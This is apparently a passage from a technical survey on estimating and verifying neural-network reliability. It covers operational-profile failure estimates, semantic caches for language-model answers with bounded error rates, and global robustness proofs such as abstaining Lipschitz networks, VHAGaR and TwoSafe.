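### Weighting results by expected use

Software engineers call the distribution of inputs in actual use the operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine it with local robustness results to estimate how often a network will misclassify its next input. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

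λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ,

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. The calculation for day and night photographs has the same form, with two cells.

They estimate each Opᵢ by fitting a smooth density to collected data, which can be unlabelled. To estimate λᵢ, they sample points from the cell and count the errors. This requires a true label for each cell, so the cells must be small enough to contain only one class. A cell with labelled data takes its label from the data. An empty cell takes the majority vote of the network's predictions. A cell containing data from two classes gets a failure rate of 1, the worst possible.

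The table shows the results for a problem with two-dimensional inputs and for two image datasets. The third column is the unweighted average over cells, and the last column is the average weighted by the operational profile.

| Data | Test error | Average failure rate of cells | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
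| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the two-dimensional points, the weighting raises the estimate because inputs are common near the boundary between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. The estimate is still much lower than the test error, which measures the same quantity directly if the test set represents actual use. One reason may be how the method labels empty cells. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method takes the wrong class as the true label and records no failures there.

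The upper confidence limit for this problem, 0.4899 per cent, also looks too low. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. If the value listed as the variance really is one, the limit should be about 0.88 per cent.

For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a generative model to compress each MNIST image to 8 numbers and each CIFAR-10 image to 16, and evaluated only the most probable cells in the compressed space. They give no confidence limits for the resulting estimates.

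They also suggest that formal verification could replace sampling within a cell. A cautious method would count any part of the cell that isn't verified as a failure. In two dimensions, a verified square half as wide as its cell covers a quarter of it. For 784-pixel images, a verified ball half as wide as its cell covers only about one part in 10²³⁶, so it would hardly change the estimate.

The operational profile can also guide testing. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) propose searching for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in use, so that testers do not spend effort on unrealistic ones.

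### Reusing answers with a measured error rate

Language-model services also have to decide whether the result for one input can be reused for a similar one. A semantic cache stores past prompts with the model's answers and returns a stored answer when a new prompt is similar enough. For example, a service that has answered "Which city is Canada's capital?" can reuse that answer for "What is the capital of Canada?" without running the model again.

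Most caches compare the embeddings of the new and cached prompts and reuse the cached answer if their similarity exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.8. *InstCache* (2024) tested a popular cache, GPTCache, at thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95, and used another language model to judge the matches. It concluded that even then, matched prompts were not reliably equivalent.

Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *vCache*, found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily, and that the best threshold varies widely from one stored prompt to another. Their system, vCache, therefore learns a separate threshold for each stored prompt. Whenever it runs the model on a new prompt, it also checks whether the nearest stored prompt's answer would have been correct. It records the result with the similarity score, s, and fits the curve

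p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))),

where p is the probability that the stored answer is correct, t is the threshold at which p reaches one half, and γ sets the steepness. To allow for having few observations, it uses a pessimistic estimate of the curve.

The user chooses a maximum error rate, δ. If p is at least 1 − δ, vCache reuses the answer. Otherwise it chooses at random, running the model with a probability of at least

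(1 − δ − p) / (1 − p).

The table shows the effect for δ = 2 per cent, taking p as known and using the smallest permitted probability of running the model.

| Probability that the stored answer is correct | Prompts answered from the cache | Errors among all answers | Errors among reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| 95% | 40% | 2% | 5% |
| 90% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% | 50% |

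The 2 per cent limit therefore applies to all answers, including fresh ones, which count as correct by definition, so reused answers can be wrong far more often than that. In the last row, vCache still occasionally returns a stored answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

Schroeder and colleagues prove that the error rate stays within δ if prompts are drawn independently from one distribution and the curve correctly describes how the probability of a correct answer depends on similarity. A change in the world can violate the first assumption. After an election, a stored answer to "Who is the prime minister?" may be wrong even for an identical prompt.

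In experiments with vCache, the observed error stayed below the limit δ, while the share of prompts answered from the cache kept rising as vCache learned. On 60,000 prompts from chatbot users, vCache had up to 12.5 times the hit rate of caches with fixed thresholds and up to 26 times fewer errors. On a classification benchmark, it beat all the alternatives for error limits above 1.5 per cent, but was more conservative below that. For long answers, another language model judged whether two answers were equivalent, so the measured error depends on that model's judgements.

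An answer counts as correct here if it matches what the language model would have said, even if the model would have been wrong. The limit on wrong reuse therefore does not guarantee that the network is accurate or robust. *Many Steps into One* (2026) re-implemented vCache with a different embedding model and tested it on tasks where the language model's own accuracy was only 8 to 38 per cent. With δ between 1 and 5 per cent, the cache answered 6 to 26 per cent of the queries, and 62 to 92 per cent of the reused answers were wrong, in line with the model's own accuracy.

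In later work, *MVR-cache* (2026) measures similarity using several vectors per prompt instead of one. To control errors, *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) calibrates a threshold on a risk score and keeps a running account of the errors, so the cache does not rely on a single calibration.

Engineers could use a similar scheme to reuse verification results. For each certified image, they would record how often the verifier also certified new images at each level of similarity, and skip the verifier when the estimated success rate was high enough. Under the same kinds of assumptions, this would limit the share of images that the system wrongly reports as robust, but it would not certify the images that skip the verifier. Without an assumed curve relating similarity to success rate, limiting the failure rate to 1 per cent near a single certified image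 takes about 300 successful verifications of similar images.

### Guarantees for every input

Global robustness is a property of the whole network, so a user who has proved it does not need to transfer results between inputs. The simplest definition would require any two inputs within distance ε of each other to get the same class. No classifier that uses more than one class can meet this requirement, because some inputs that close together always lie on opposite sides of a decision boundary, so a workable definition has to make an exception near the boundaries.

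Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the network abstain. Their definition requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them. To build such a network, they use a Lipschitz constant Kᵢ for each class's score yᵢ. If class j has the highest score, the network gives that answer only if

yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every other class i.

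This is the margin check of Tsuzuku and colleagues with a separate constant for each class, so every answer is robust within ε. Two inputs up to 2ε apart can't receive different answers, because their certified balls would overlap.

In the small example network, moving each input by up to 0.1 changes A's score by at most 0.4 and B's by at most 0.2. At (0.6, 0.4), A scores 1.9 and B scores 1.1. These changes can reduce A's lead of 0.8 by at most 0.6, so the network's answer is still A after any such move from this point.

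Bounding the margin directly gives a tighter rule. The margin can change by at most 0.4, so the network answers whenever the margin is above 0.4. It still abstains at (0.15, 0.15), where the margin is 0.3, even though every input within 0.1 of that point belongs to class A.

Each answer comes with a certificate that takes almost no extra computation, but the network gives fewer answers. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues reached 63 per cent certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, more than any earlier method they compared. On the other 37 per cent of the images, the network abstained or gave the wrong class. The network must be specially trained to keep its Lipschitz constants small, but the approach can scale to networks as large as Hu and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks.

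### Thresholds for existing networks

For networks without such training, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool that searches for the smallest m such that every input with a margin of at least m keeps its class under a given change. In the small network, m is 0.4 for changes of up to 0.1 per coordinate. The input (0.7, 0.3) has exactly this margin, and moving it to (0.8, 0.2) reduces the margin to zero.

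VHAGaR uses mixed-integer programming on two copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the changed input. It adds constraints that link the neurons in the two copies and uses an adversarial attack to guide the search. If it runs out of time, it returns lower and upper bounds on the threshold.

The tests covered networks of 20 to 2,077 neurons, with a limit of three hours per run. The table shows MNIST results for an adversarially trained network with 100 neurons and a convolutional one with 2,077. All figures are percentages of the largest margin that any possible image can produce. The thresholds are averages over pairs of an original class and a wrong class.

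| Neurons | Change | Threshold | Highest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| 100 | ℓ∞, up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 2,077 | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 | Small square in the corner blacked out | 2% | 42% |
| 2,077 | Rotation by 10 degrees | 79% | 42% |
| 2,077 | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels each way | 99% | 42% |

For rotations and shifts, the average threshold is well above the margin of even the most confidently classified real image, so the guarantee would cover hardly any digits. These changes also matter most for transfer, because they alter many pixels without changing the image's meaning.

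VHAGaR's thresholds can be high even if the network classifies rotated digits correctly, because VHAGaR has to consider every possible image, including noise. Nobody has a formal definition of a meaningful image that could be used to exclude the noise. In a test of 70,000 images from the dataset, the most confident ones whose classification a 10-degree rotation could change had margins of only 15 per cent on average. This suggests that many more digits are safe than the thresholds guarantee, but it does not prove it for new ones.

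### Comparing pairs of inputs with a confidence condition

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, apply softmax to the class scores and take the highest resulting probability as the network's confidence. Their definition requires that

for all x and x′ within ε, if confidence(x) > κ, then class(N(x)) = class(N(x′)).

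Computer scientists call this a two-safety property because a counterexample consists of two runs of the network. The definition can also express fairness by comparing people who differ in a sensitive attribute such as gender. Athavale and colleagues verify the property by giving Marabou two copies of the network and a linear approximation of softmax. They evaluated the method only on networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons.

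Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, extended this to 500 ReLU neurons and 561 inputs with a tool called TwoSafe. It tracks bounds on the difference between the two runs as well as on each run. For an input between 0 and 1 and an ε of 0.1, it writes the two values as

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and x′ = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃,

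where each e ranges from −1 to 1. Both values can reach any point between 0 and 1, but they share the term 0.45e₁, so they never differ by more than 0.1. If the two values varied independently, the verifier would have to allow for differences of up to 1.

The 2026 paper also introduces a weaker property, which requires two inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident about both. This suits systems that pass low-confidence cases to a person. In the small network, the original property holds at a confidence of 0.60, a margin of about 0.4. The weaker one holds at 0.55, a margin of 0.2, because breaking it would require the change of 0.4 to move the network from a margin of 0.2 for one class to a margin of 0.2 for the other.

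The table gives the lowest confidence level at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The lowest level tested was 0.6.

| Network | ReLU neurons | Inputs | ε | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification at CERN | 80 | 16 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu, part of the input space | 300 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
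| Activity recognition | 500 | 561 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. At ε = 0.001, verifying the activity-recognition network took seconds, while the smaller but deeper ACAS Xu network took nearly two hours at the lowest levels. The activity-recognition network had also been trained with a penalty on large weights, which helps verification.

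Researchers had already analyzed larger networks for a different property, the most the scores can change when the input moves by ε. According to *A Tool for Neural Network Global Robustness Certification and Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the best methods then handled at most several thousand neurons. A bound on the change in scores, like a Lipschitz constant, still has to be compared with each input's margin.

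Confidence thresholds from different networks are not directly comparable. Multiplying the small network's final scores by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence at (0.6, 0.4) from 0.69 to 0.9997. It also raises the threshold for the original property from 0.60 to 0.98. A threshold is useful only if enough real inputs exceed it.

The distances in these proofs are also small. The activity-recognition inputs range from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is 0.05 per cent of the range. Two recordings of the same person walking could easily differ by more than that. If the network is confident enough about both, the global proof guarantees that each keeps its class under small changes, but not that the two recordings get the same class.
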